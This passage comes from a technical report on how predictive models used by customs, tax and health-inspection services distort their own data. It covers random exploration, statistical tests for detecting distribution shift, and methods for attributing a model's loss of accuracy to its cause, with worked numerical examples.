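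Their data come from four unnamed African countries and cover about 420,000 to 4.17 million imports per country over several years. Between 1.6% and 8.2% of the imports were fraudulent. Officers there had inspected nearly every import, so the researchers could hide the results and reveal only those for the imports that a simulated customs service chose to inspect. The service inspected 10% of imports, or 2% in one country where fraud was rare and easy to spot. After each batch, it retrained the model on what it had found.

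The method, which Mai and colleagues call ADAPT, sets the exploratory share in two steps. It first measures how much the newest declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks and scores the difference from 0 to 1. A score of 0.30 limits the share to between 5% and 55%, so between 50 and 550 of every 1,000 inspections would be random. It then favours the shares within that range that have produced a high proportion of frauds in earlier rounds, giving recent rounds more weight.

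Each country needed a different amount of exploration, and Mai and colleagues report that ADAPT gradually found a suitable share in each. They compared it with the best choice possible with the whole dataset. The experiment is good evidence against copying another agency's percentage. But ADAPT's first signal uses only the declarations, so it would miss a new legal definition of fraud that left them unchanged. The second signal might catch the change, but it also has a weakness, because random checks find fewer frauds immediately and their benefit comes later.

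### The price of random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It runs separate targeted audits to recover money. The IRS trains its main risk formula only on the random audits, so audits chosen by the formula don't become its training data.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes. The simulation treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year a simulated tax agency could audit 600 returns out of more than 10,000. It had 500 facts about each return, and it learned an audit's result a year later. In the first two years it chose every audit at random. After that, it used a random forest to predict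 how much extra tax each audit would bring in.

The table compares four ways of choosing whom to inspect. *Bias* is the average error in the estimate of misreporting over 20 repetitions, and *spread* is the standard deviation of the error.

| Audits | Revenue over nine years | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
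| 90% highest, 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Setting aside a tenth of the audits for random checks cut the bias by more than half. It cost $2.3 million, or about 5% of the revenue, though the margins of error on the two revenue figures overlap. It also led to about 11 more fruitless audits a year, which burden taxpayers who did nothing wrong.

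Henderson and colleagues devised the weighted lottery, which they call Adaptive Bin Sampling. It sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, favours the riskier groups, and picks at random within a group. Every return has a known chance of an audit, apart from any that the agency chooses to audit for certain. An audited return that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten returns in the estimate. This weighting removes the bias in theory and nearly removed it in the simulation.

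The lottery's estimates varied a great deal, however. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with about 10% for the 90:10 mixture. On these figures, the mixture would usually have come closer to the truth despite its bias. Henderson and colleagues still consider a method without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes, with good reason, since an agency can't measure the bias outside a simulation. More audits would also reduce the lottery's spread, to roughly 6% with 15,000 a year instead of 600.

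The simulated agency raised the most revenue when it did no deliberate exploration. Henderson and colleagues suggest that prediction errors and year-to-year changes in the returns made the agency explore by accident, and they warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. The agency also began with two years of random audits. A department whose records all come from targeted visits would lack that random data, so this result doesn't show that it can do without random inspections.

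A health department can similarly estimate how many violations it would miss by choosing some premises at random. Suppose targeted visits find a violation 30% of the time and random ones 15%. If the department makes 400 visits at random instead of targeting them, it will find about 60 fewer violations. But it will learn the citation rate for all premises to within about 3.5 percentage points and get training data on premises that the model would not have selected. Halving the margin of error takes 1,600 random visits, which would find about 240 fewer violations than targeted ones, so beyond a certain size a larger sample may not be worth the additional violations missed.

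### What the simulations assume

In the urn model, a district's crime rate stays the same however many patrols it gets. In the police trial where predictions suddenly got worse, the project head believed that patrols had scattered the crime. If so, police would discover less crime where they patrolled, which would counteract a runaway feedback loop. The customs and tax simulations replay old records, so their importers and taxpayers can't change their behaviour when inspections are chosen differently. The companies in Sedee's simulation can, but they react according to rules that he wrote.

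The simulations also assume unrealistically accurate records. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate in every district. They acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and that their correction may fail without this assumption. If officers in district A record twice as large a share of the offences they meet as officers in district B, the corrected urn will produce the wrong ratio of crime between the two districts. Random inspections don't solve this either. The tax simulation also treats each audit's result as correct, although the IRS adjusts its estimates for misreporting that audits miss.

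Inspectors may also search harder when they know a model has flagged a place. Inspections would then be stricter where scores are higher, and even a useless model could appear to improve. The urn, customs and tax simulations leave this out, so they may understate the danger.

The loop would not distort an inspection service's records if staff inspected every premises anyway. If the officer in the urn model visited both districts every day, discoveries would follow the true rates and there would be no runaway feedback. Chicago's model was meant to change only the order of visits, and it could have avoided this kind of loop if inspectors had reached every restaurant.

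Few services inspect everything. *GraphFC* (2023), another customs study, describes inspection rates above 90% as rare, and the four African countries in Mai and colleagues' data planned to inspect less. Even when a service inspects everything, the order of visits can affect what inspectors find, because an early visit may prompt an owner to clean up and inspectors are more likely to find warm food in summer.

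## Statistical tests for detecting a shift

Outside a simulation, a health department can test only its own records. It has a restaurant's features and the model's prediction before an inspection, but it records the outcome afterward. For a model that predicts reoffending, the outcome may not be known for two years. Tests on features and predictions can therefore give an earlier warning than tests on outcomes, but they miss more kinds of change.

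### Tests on the features

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to monitor credit-scoring models. An analyst sorts the values of one feature into bins and compares each bin's share of the old records, pᵢ, with its share of the new ones, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose the feature is the time since a restaurant's last inspection, with bins for under six months, six to twelve months, and over a year. In the training data, the bins hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the restaurants. After staff cuts, the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first bin contributes −0.2 × ln 0.6 = 0.10, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.14, so the index is 0.24.

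*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. By this rule, the change in the example is small, even though the share of restaurants without a visit for over a year has doubled.

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these limits without considering how often they cause false alarms or missed changes. Those error rates depend on the number of records. When nothing has changed, a three-bin index exceeds 0.24 by chance about 5% of the time if each period has 50 records. With 1,000 records in each period, the corresponding limit is 0.012. An index of 0.05 would then be strong evidence of a change, but people following the rule of thumb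 would ignore it. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) concludes that fixed limits indicate a need for a new model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

Two-sample tests avoid this problem by calculating how likely a difference would be if both sets of records came from the same distribution. For a numerical feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the example, the share of restaurants inspected within the past six months fell from 50% to 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

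Testing one feature at a time can miss a change in how features combine. If half of a city's inspections are at cafés and half are in the north, both shares can stay the same even if the inspected cafés shift from being spread evenly across the city to all being in the north. Maximum mean discrepancy, which tests many features at once, would detect this. It compares pairs of records from the same period with pairs from different periods, and flags a shift if the pairs from different periods are clearly less alike.

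Another method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. On 1,000 records not used in training, half old and half new, chance alone would give an accuracy of at least 52.6% only about 5% of the time. The records that the classifier labels new with the highest confidence also help to explain the change. For example, most of them might be food trucks.

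Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, suggest finding the true outcomes for those records to see whether the model gets them wrong, because many detectable shifts are harmless. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found a statistically significant difference between the official training and test images. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which did not noticeably harm the model.

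None of these tests can detect a change that affects only the legal definition of a violation, such as a higher temperature limit for chilled food, because the link between the features and the outcome changes while the features stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this by changing only that link. All of its monitoring measures stayed exactly the same in every period.

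The change reaches the features later if they include past violations. In a city with annual visits, that could take a year. The feature tests may detect it then, but the department will already have a year of outcomes it could have tested directly.

### Tests on the predictions

Each prediction summarises a case's features in one number, giving more weight to the features that affect the prediction most. An analyst can apply a two-sample test to the predictions instead of testing every feature separately. If the change is a label shift, the analyst can also use the predictions to estimate how far the outcome rate has moved.

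Take the mild winter that doubled the number of kitchens with rats, and suppose the true rate rose from 10% to 20%. In earlier inspections, the model flagged 70% of infested kitchens and 10% of clean ones. It used to flag 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 16% of all kitchens, and now it flags 22%. An analyst who doesn't yet have any new inspection results can work backwards:

new infestation rate = (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 20%

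This is the same calculation as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, with the model in place of the inspector. The 70% and 10% come from a confusion matrix, a table of predictions against known outcomes. With more than two outcomes, such as pass, pass with conditions and fail, the analyst solves one equation per outcome. The equations have a single solution only if the matrix is invertible. With two outcomes, the model must therefore flag infested and clean kitchens at different rates, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

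The method also amplifies sampling error. In a sample of 1,000 kitchens, the flagged share is uncertain by about 2.6 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.60 increases this to 4.3 points, which doesn't include any error in the 70% and 10% figures.

The estimate assumes that infested and clean kitchens each look the same in the data as they used to. Suppose the infestation rate is still 10%, but the city has launched an app that makes complaining easier, so the model now flags 75% of infested kitchens and 20% of clean ones. It would flag 25.5% of all kitchens, and the formula would put the infestation rate at 26%. An analyst who only wants to know whether something has changed can worry less about this assumption. Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on a model's predictions detected many kinds of shift that violated this assumption.

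But predictions depend only on features, so these tests, like the feature tests, cannot detect a change that leaves the features the same. If inspectors begin to miss half of the rats, the model still flags 22% of kitchens and the estimated rate stays at 20%, while the recorded rate falls to 10%. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank company shares, proves that no monitor based only on a model's scores can detect such a change better than chance.

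### Tests on the outcomes

A change in strictness or in the law shows up first in the recorded outcomes, but a single week's figures are usually too noisy to reveal it. A cumulative-sum chart detects the change by adding up small deviations over many weeks.

Suppose a department makes 100 inspections a week and normally cites 15.6% of premises. It wants to notice if the rate drops to the 11.52% of the earlier example. Halfway between the two is 13.56 citations a week. Each week, the analyst adds 13.56 to the running total S and subtracts the actual number of citations c, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative:

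Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 13.56 − cₜ)

The total tends to fall by about two a week at the old rate, so it stays near zero, and to rise by about two a week at the new rate. If the department sets the alarm at 15, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about eight weeks after the drop and a false alarm roughly once a decade. Setting the alarm at 10 shortens the delay to five to six weeks but produces a false alarm about every two years.

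This chart would give misleading signals in a city like Chicago, where inspectors find more food-temperature violations in summer. The analyst can allow for the season by replacing the fixed 13.56 with a figure based on the model's predictions for each week's premises. The chart then responds when inspectors cite fewer premises than the model predicts, and it is largely unaffected by changes in the mix of premises that the model already takes into account.

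Even so, opposite changes can cancel out. If northern inspectors become stricter and southern ones more lenient, the total may not change. Separate charts for the two areas would show both shifts, but each extra chart increases the chance of a false alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart works best when the analyst knows roughly what size of change to look for. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) doesn't need this information. It keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window grows while the results are stable and shrinks after a change.

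Analysts often apply ADWIN to a model's error rate, which can cause a different kind of false alarm. Suppose a model flags 70% of the premises that inspectors cite and 10% of those they don't. If inspectors cite 20% of premises, the model is wrong about 14% of them (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the citation rate doubles to 40%, the model is wrong about 18%, even though it still flags the same share of each group. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, recommend monitoring the shares flagged in each group (here 70% and 10%) separately. In their tests on artificial streams and four real datasets, this caused no excess false alarms when only the outcome rate changed. A health department would still want to chart the citation rate separately, since a doubling matters even if the model works as well as before on each group.

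Whether to monitor a model's errors depends on the purpose. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm only when a model's average error rises too far above its level under normal conditions. This suits a manager who wants to ignore harmless shifts. But the average error can stay the same while the service changes, for instance if citations become harder to predict in one district and easier in another. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of the field, therefore considers error-based methods generally unsuitable for monitoring the underlying process.

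### Outcomes that arrive late

Outcome tests can't be run until outcomes are known. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison in January, and courts reconvict 300 of them within two years, half of those in the first year. At the end of the first year, the ministry has final outcomes for only 150 people, all of them reconvicted, because nobody has yet gone two years without a reconviction. A monitor that used every outcome as soon as it arrived would calculate a reconviction rate of 100%, when the true two-year rate is 30%.

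The ministry can avoid this by waiting until two years have passed for everyone, but then a change in sentencing takes at least two years to show up fully. Monitoring reconvictions within six months would be faster, but a backlog in the courts could then look like a fall in reoffending.

Prati and de Faria propose using the model's predicted probability, adjusted to match recent outcomes, as a provisional estimate until the actual outcome arrives. A person with a predicted risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a reconviction. In their experiments, this recovered the model's recall (the share of positive cases it identifies) in some real settings, but only partly corrected other measures of accuracy. The method also has a weakness in detecting a shift, because the adjustment is based on cases decided before the shift and takes time to catch up.

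Delay makes rare outcomes especially hard to monitor. Suppose investigators find fraud in 1% of cases. A monitoring window of about 300 cases has a 5% chance of containing no fraud, and without any fraud, nobody can calculate what share the model caught. If results arrive 500 cases late, the window has to be about 800 cases long to keep that chance at 5%, by Prati and de Faria's formula. If the agency also investigates only a random fifth of cases, the window has to be about 2,000 cases long.

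Those figures are based on the assumption that frauds arrive independently, but real ones may come in bursts, for example when investigators uncover a ring. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, one type of case made up about 8% of the total but came in bursts. If those cases had arrived independently, fewer than 1% of 60-case windows would have contained none of them, but in the simulation about 58% contained none. Some monitoring software gives such windows a score of 0 or 1, which can make a model appear to fail or recover suddenly.

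### How many inspections a test needs

If a department knows when a change took place, it can compare the recorded rates before and after. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of inspections needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a drop from 15.6% to 11.52% therefore requires 7.84 × 0.2336 / 0.001665, or about 1,100 inspections in each period.

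Chicago made about 2,400 routine inspections in the first quarter of 2018, so collecting 1,100 would have taken about six weeks. If the drop affected only one of nine equally busy regions, collecting that many in the region would have taken about a year. Detecting a drop half as large, to 13.56%, takes about 4,700 inspections in each period.

A department with many years of stable records can treat the old rate as known, and then needs only about 580 inspections after the change to detect the shift. Chicago's old rate was not stable, so this would not work there.

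Differences between inspectors can also distort the test's result. If individual inspectors varied as much as Chicago's six groups did, replacing all three dozen inspectors would typically move the citywide rate up or down by about 2.4 percentage points. More inspections by the same people would not reduce this variation. A department whose staff changed around the time of a new law should therefore compare only inspectors who worked both before and after it, or it could mistake the effect of new staff for that of the law.

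### Known dates and repeated tests

The calculation above assumes a single test on a date fixed in advance, such as the day a new food code takes effect. A department that doesn't know when a change might come has to test repeatedly. If it makes 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each weekly test then uses a level of about 0.1%, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.30. Detecting the same drop now takes about 2,400 inspections in each period instead of 1,100.

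Scanning has a second disadvantage. Just after a change, most records in the latest batch still predate it, which makes the difference look smaller. When half the batch is new, the apparent drop is half its real size. If the date of the change is known, a test can avoid this by comparing the records from before that date with those from after it.

The advantage disappears if an analyst looks at a graph, picks the date where the rate seems to fall, and then tests that date. This amounts to testing every date and reporting only the best result.

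Testing more features produces more false alarms. Chicago's model has 16 features, and testing each of them every week would mean 832 tests a year. At the 5% level, about 42 of those tests would give a false alarm if nothing had changed. Staff who have investigated a few dozen false alarms may well ignore an alarm caused by a real shift.

Correcting for many tests increases the amount of data needed, but looking for small differences can increase it far more. *Available Guardrails* illustrates this with a related task, proving that a model's error rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, the proof requires 179 examples for one group of cases and 450 per group for fifty groups. If the true rate is 9%, the fifty groups need 13,407 examples each. A department can therefore monitor several regions for large changes, but it won't have enough examples to detect tiny ones.

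Gradual changes are also hard to detect. Suppose the recorded rate falls from 15.6% to 11.52% in ten equal monthly steps of about 0.4 percentage points. Reliably detecting a single step by comparing each month with the one before would take over 120,000 inspections a month. Comparing each month with the original training data works much better, because the difference grows with each step.

Some monitors account for repeated testing without needing the number of tests fixed in advance. A conformal test martingale tracks the winnings of a gambler who keeps betting that the data have changed, and raises an alarm when the winnings are large enough. During a long period without change, the gambler loses money and has to win it back before the alarm can sound. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that standard versions took longer to detect a shift the later it came, while the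 timing hardly affected its own version. That version would suit a department whose food code stays the same for ten years.

### How well the tests perform

Rabanser and colleagues made one of the best-known comparisons of these methods. They altered sets of images of digits and everyday objects, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing some of one class, and counted how often each test detected the change at the 5% significance level. The table shows some of the results by the number of new images available.

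| | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on each raw feature | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Tests on the model's predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The same, small shifts only | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| The same, large shifts only | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Tests on the predicted probabilities were the best overall, and any agency with a working model already has those probabilities. But even with 10,000 images, these tests missed almost half of the small shifts. These shifts all changed either the images themselves or the mix of classes, so the results don't show how well the tests would detect a new legal definition.

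In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) closely reproduced several of these results, then tested that harder case on 20 artificial data streams from five families. In these streams, the features keep the same distribution while the rule linking them to the outcome changes. The stability index and similar tests on single columns detected nothing in four of the five families, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the data were generated. Four tests that examined features and outcomes together detected the change in every family.

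That perfect score came from clean, artificial data. Pullu and colleagues also used 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, adding invented outcomes and then changing some of them. When they changed about 5 to 10% of the outcomes, the best test gave an alarm for 80.4% of the affected blocks of data and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. They set its threshold using some of the same unaffected blocks, so the true false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher. When they changed less than 0.6% of the outcomes, no test reliably distinguished affected from unaffected blocks. Three of the five tests gave an alarm for nearly every block, affected or not.

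*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared two software packages for detecting shifts in images taken from above. Detection generally improved with more images, but some tests worked well with the smallest batches and others needed much larger ones. The same test could do well with one model and badly with another, so an agency should try a test on its own model before relying on it.

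Large, sudden shifts are easier to detect. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitored models that screen text for unsafe content, and changed the text by paraphrasing it or mixing languages. The monitor eventually gave an alarm in all 800 trials. In 694 trials (86.8%), it also met a stricter standard, which required no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. A shorter monitoring window gave faster warnings but slightly more false alarms, much like the lower alarm limit on the cumulative-sum chart.

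*Available Guardrails* reports a much weaker result when the link between inputs and outcomes changes slightly. The experiment used a model that sorts requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. The researchers left the requests unchanged but turned some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors, with a severity of 2.5%. Their monitor checked two signals at 40 points, applied a Bonferroni correction and received the true answer for 5% of requests. It detected the shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

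If each probe is one request, the monitor had true answers for only about 100 requests, and the shift would have added two or three errors among them. The low detection rate would then be due to the small number of known outcomes, and a different statistical test would not have helped much. A health department that inspects a twentieth of its premises has a similar problem when its inspectors become slightly more lenient.

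### Which changes each test can detect

In the table below, "yes" assumes the department has enough records and the effects don't cancel out. "Definition" means what the law counts as a violation, and "recording" means how the service codes and stores its findings. Tests that use outcomes respond to almost every type of change, so their alarms alone don't identify the cause.

| Test | Selection | Strictness | Definition | Recording | Conduct |
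|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features: stability index, two-sample tests, old-or-new classifier | If the mix of features changes | Only later, through past violations | Only later, through past violations | If a feature's coding changes | If the features change too |
| Predictions: two-sample tests, confusion-matrix estimate | If the mix of predictions changes | Only later, through past violations | Only later, through past violations | If the model uses the altered feature | If the predictions change too |
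| Recorded rate: cumulative-sum chart, adaptive window, before-and-after test | If the newly chosen premises have a different rate | Yes | Yes | If the outcome's coding changes | Yes |
| Outcomes compared with predictions | If staff choose premises using facts the model lacks | Yes | Yes | If the coding of a feature or the outcome changes | Yes, unless the model predicted the change |
| Features and outcomes tested together | If the mix of features or their link to outcomes changes | Yes | Yes | If the coding of a feature or the outcome changes | Yes |

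## Working out what changed and repairing the model

An alarm can go off for the wrong reason. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models pretrained for tables of data, reports a test meant to change only the outcome labels, which a detector that monitors the features can't detect. On one dataset the detector still raised an alarm, because the relabelling had slightly changed which records were in the sample.

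A department that gets an alarm should first check for problems in the data, such as a renamed code or an empty column. If the records are in order, it can work out how much of the lost accuracy comes from a change in the mix of cases and how much from a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to do this. Suppose a department inspects only cafés and food trucks, and its model makes these errors:

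| | Share of old inspections | Share of new inspections | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafés | 80% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Food trucks | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The model used to be wrong about 14% of premises (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30) and is now wrong about 34%, an increase of 20 percentage points.

If an analyst changes the mix first and keeps the old error rates, the overall error is 26%, so the mix accounts for 12 points and the link for the other 8. If the analyst changes the error rates first and keeps the old mix, the overall error is 16%, so the link accounts for only 2 points. The answers differ because the link changed only for food trucks, which used to be rare.

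Cai and colleagues compare the error rates at a shared mix, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both periods. If p(x) is the share of old cases with features x and q(x) the share of new ones, the shared mix is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In the example this is 0.16 for both types, so the shared mix is half cafés and half food trucks. The split then has three steps:

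- Moving from the old mix to the shared mix, with the old error rates, raises the error from 14% to 20%.
- Replacing the old error rates with the new ones, at the shared mix, raises it from 20% to 25%.
- Moving from the shared mix to the new mix, with the new error rates, raises it from 25% to 34%.

The changed mix accounts for 6 + 9 = 15 points and the changed link for 5. The shared mix can be defined in other ways, and Cai and colleagues found that the choice rarely altered their broad conclusions. But in this example the link's part has come out at 2, 5 and 8 points, so a department should treat such figures as rough.

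The shared mix also handles cases that exist in only one period. If inspectors had never visited a food truck before, trucks would have no old error rate to compare with the new one. They would have no weight in the shared mix, and the model's mistakes on them would count in the last step.

With many features, the analyst cannot draw up such a table and instead trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, as in some detection tests. If there are equal numbers of both, the analyst weights each old record by its estimated probability of being new, and each new record by its estimated probability of being old. The weighted error rates estimate the 20% and 25% in the example. This method requires outcomes from the new period, but fewer than fitting a new model would.

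Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict employment from 2018 census data. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew what had caused each loss of accuracy. When the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, the method attributed most of the loss to the mix of people, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained only people of that age, reweighting couldn't help because there were no older people to give more weight to, but adding records from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

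In another test, they fitted a model to West Virginia's records, leaving out education, and used the model in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in the link between the model's inputs and the outcome. When they added education and refitted the model, still only on West Virginia's records, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

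A missing variable can cause the same problem in inspections. In the earlier example, the share of visits that followed a complaint fell from half to a fifth, and the recorded rate fell from 15.6% to 11.52%. For a model without data on complaints, this is a change in the link between its inputs and the outcome. But in both years, inspectors cited 22.4% of premises with a complaint and 8.8% of those without one. If the analyst adds the reason for each visit to the data, the change in the mix of visits explains the whole fall.

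The method can't separate the possible causes of a change in the link between a restaurant's features and its recorded outcome. A new legal definition, laxer inspectors and cleaner kitchens all change that link.

### Results from census data

Liu, Wang and colleagues used this method in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023) to find out which kind of change does more harm in practice. They built WhyShift, a collection of test cases, from US census surveys and traffic records, and compared 22 prediction methods in more than 86,000 configurations. The table gives their results for the census data. They created the last case in the table by sampling people of different ages.

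| Outcome predicted | Training data | New data | Accuracy lost (points) | Part due to the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Same address a year ago | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

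The link also dominated in the two traffic cases. Across all the comparisons in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, it accounted for over half of the loss 87.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.)

Almost all of these comparisons are between places, but a public service usually applies its model in the same place in a later year. Liu and colleagues also compared 2010 with later years in New York and California. In all four comparisons where accuracy fell by more than 5 points, the changed mix reduced accuracy more than the changed link did. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduced these census prediction tasks, likewise found that a national model of income fitted to 2014 data lost only a little accuracy by 2018, while moving a model between states had unpredictable results. The evidence that the changed link usually matters more therefore doesn't apply to an agency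 whose model was fitted to its own older records.

The health-insurance comparison spans 2014, when the main parts of the Affordable Care Act took effect. The Act gave states money to open Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more adults. The prediction task covers people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, many of whom the Act could affect. A person of a given age and income might have no insurance in 2010 but be on Medicaid in 2017, which is a concept shift.

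Yet the link accounted for only 13% of the loss in New York, or about 0.8 points, and Liu and colleagues do not discuss the Act in their main text. New York had already opened public insurance to many poor adults before 2014, so the Act probably changed less there than in most states. The link can also change without lowering overall accuracy. Suppose 60% of a group had public insurance in 2010 and the model predicts that everyone in it does. If the Act raises the share to 75%, the model becomes more accurate for this group, which can offset losses in other groups. The New York result therefore does not establish whether the Act had an effect.

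The comparison of Nebraska with Louisiana may provide more evidence about the Act. It uses data from 2018, when Louisiana had expanded Medicaid and Nebraska had not. But the two states differ in many other ways that could change the link.

*Medicaid Coverage across the Income Distribution under the Affordable Care Act* (Courtemanche, Marton and Yelowitz, 2019) separates the law's effects from other changes. It compares coverage from 2012 to 2017 in nine states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 with coverage in 12 states that did not. None of the 21 states had previously expanded Medicaid to able-bodied working-age adults. An analyst could fit a prediction model to 2013 data from both groups, then measure how much more accuracy it later lost in the nine expansion states because the link between its inputs and the outcome had changed.

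Liu and colleagues also used a split to find a repair. When they moved a model from California to Puerto Rico, the link changed most for groups such as college-educated people in business and education jobs. They guessed that language mattered and added each person's command of English from the census survey, which reduced the loss from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same feature made no significant difference when they moved the model to South Dakota, so a repair that works for one change may not help with another.

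### Attribution by subgroup and variable

A model's average accuracy can hide a large loss in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT to look for such groups. (These researchers are not the team that studied Chicago's inspectors.) The user sets a minimum group size and a minimum loss of accuracy. SHIFT then tests whether any group exceeds both, separately for changes in the mix and in the link. If it finds one, it tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the loss.

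One case from Singh and colleagues closely resembles a change in a public agency's records. A model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Their method identified the number of emergency visits as the main explanation for both kinds of change. This led them to suspect that the variable's meaning had changed, and they found that the two hospitals extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected that one column, which required no retraining, the changed mix no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group.

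In a simulation with 8,000 records from each period, the method found a changed link in a small subgroup only 56% of the time. It also lists a variable as a possible explanation whenever the data can't rule it out, so a department with few records may get a long list.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a simpler method for credit scores that no longer separate good borrowers from bad ones. The analyst tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the loss of separation, then whether a broader covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to the model's own decline. In an inspection service, the last step would be risky because the remainder would also include every change in how strictly inspectors judge.

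### Designs that isolate one cause

To work out how much each cause contributed to the change in the link between the model's inputs and the outcome, a department has to collect data in which only one thing can differ. Choosing some premises for inspection at random in both periods rules out changes in how premises are selected. Two other designs separate the effects of changes in the inspectors and the rules from the effects of changes in the kitchens.

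In Daniel Ho's King County trial, both inspectors in a pair saw the same kitchen on the same day under the same health code, so only their judgement could explain a difference in their findings. A department that suspects a new training course has made its staff more lenient could pair inspectors who have taken the course with inspectors who haven't.

Joint visits also require fewer inspections than a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the course lowered strictness from 70% to 49.6%, as in the earlier example. A before-and-after comparison needs about 1,100 inspections in each period, or 2,200 in total, to detect the resulting drop in citations reliably. If the two inspectors in each pair make their mistakes independently, about 610 joint visits, or 1,220 inspections, are enough. A difference between the inspectors would also identify the cause, which a drop over time can't do.

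Under stronger assumptions, pairs can also be used to estimate how many breaches both inspectors miss. Suppose inspector A cites 140 of 1,000 premises, inspector B cites 100, and 70 of these are the same. If neither ever cites premises that comply, and each overlooks breaches independently of the other, then A found 70 of the 100 breaches that B found, so A's strictness is about 70%. B found 70 of A's 140, so B's is about 50%. A's 140 citations are then about 70% of all the breaches, which means that about 200 premises are in breach and both inspectors missed about 30 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by catching some twice.

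The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If both inspectors also wrongly cited 2% of the clean premises, the calculation would give about 257 premises in breach instead of 200. If some breaches are obvious and others well hidden, the inspectors will tend to find the same ones, and the estimate will be too low. Inspectors may also be more careful than usual when a colleague is with them.

When the rules change, the equivalent design is to code the same cases under both the old and new rules. When the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) for causes of death, statisticians coded a set of death certificates under both. For each cause, they divided the number of deaths under the new rules by the number under the old ones. Because the deaths are the same, this comparability ratio shows how much of a jump in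 the statistics comes from the change in coding alone.

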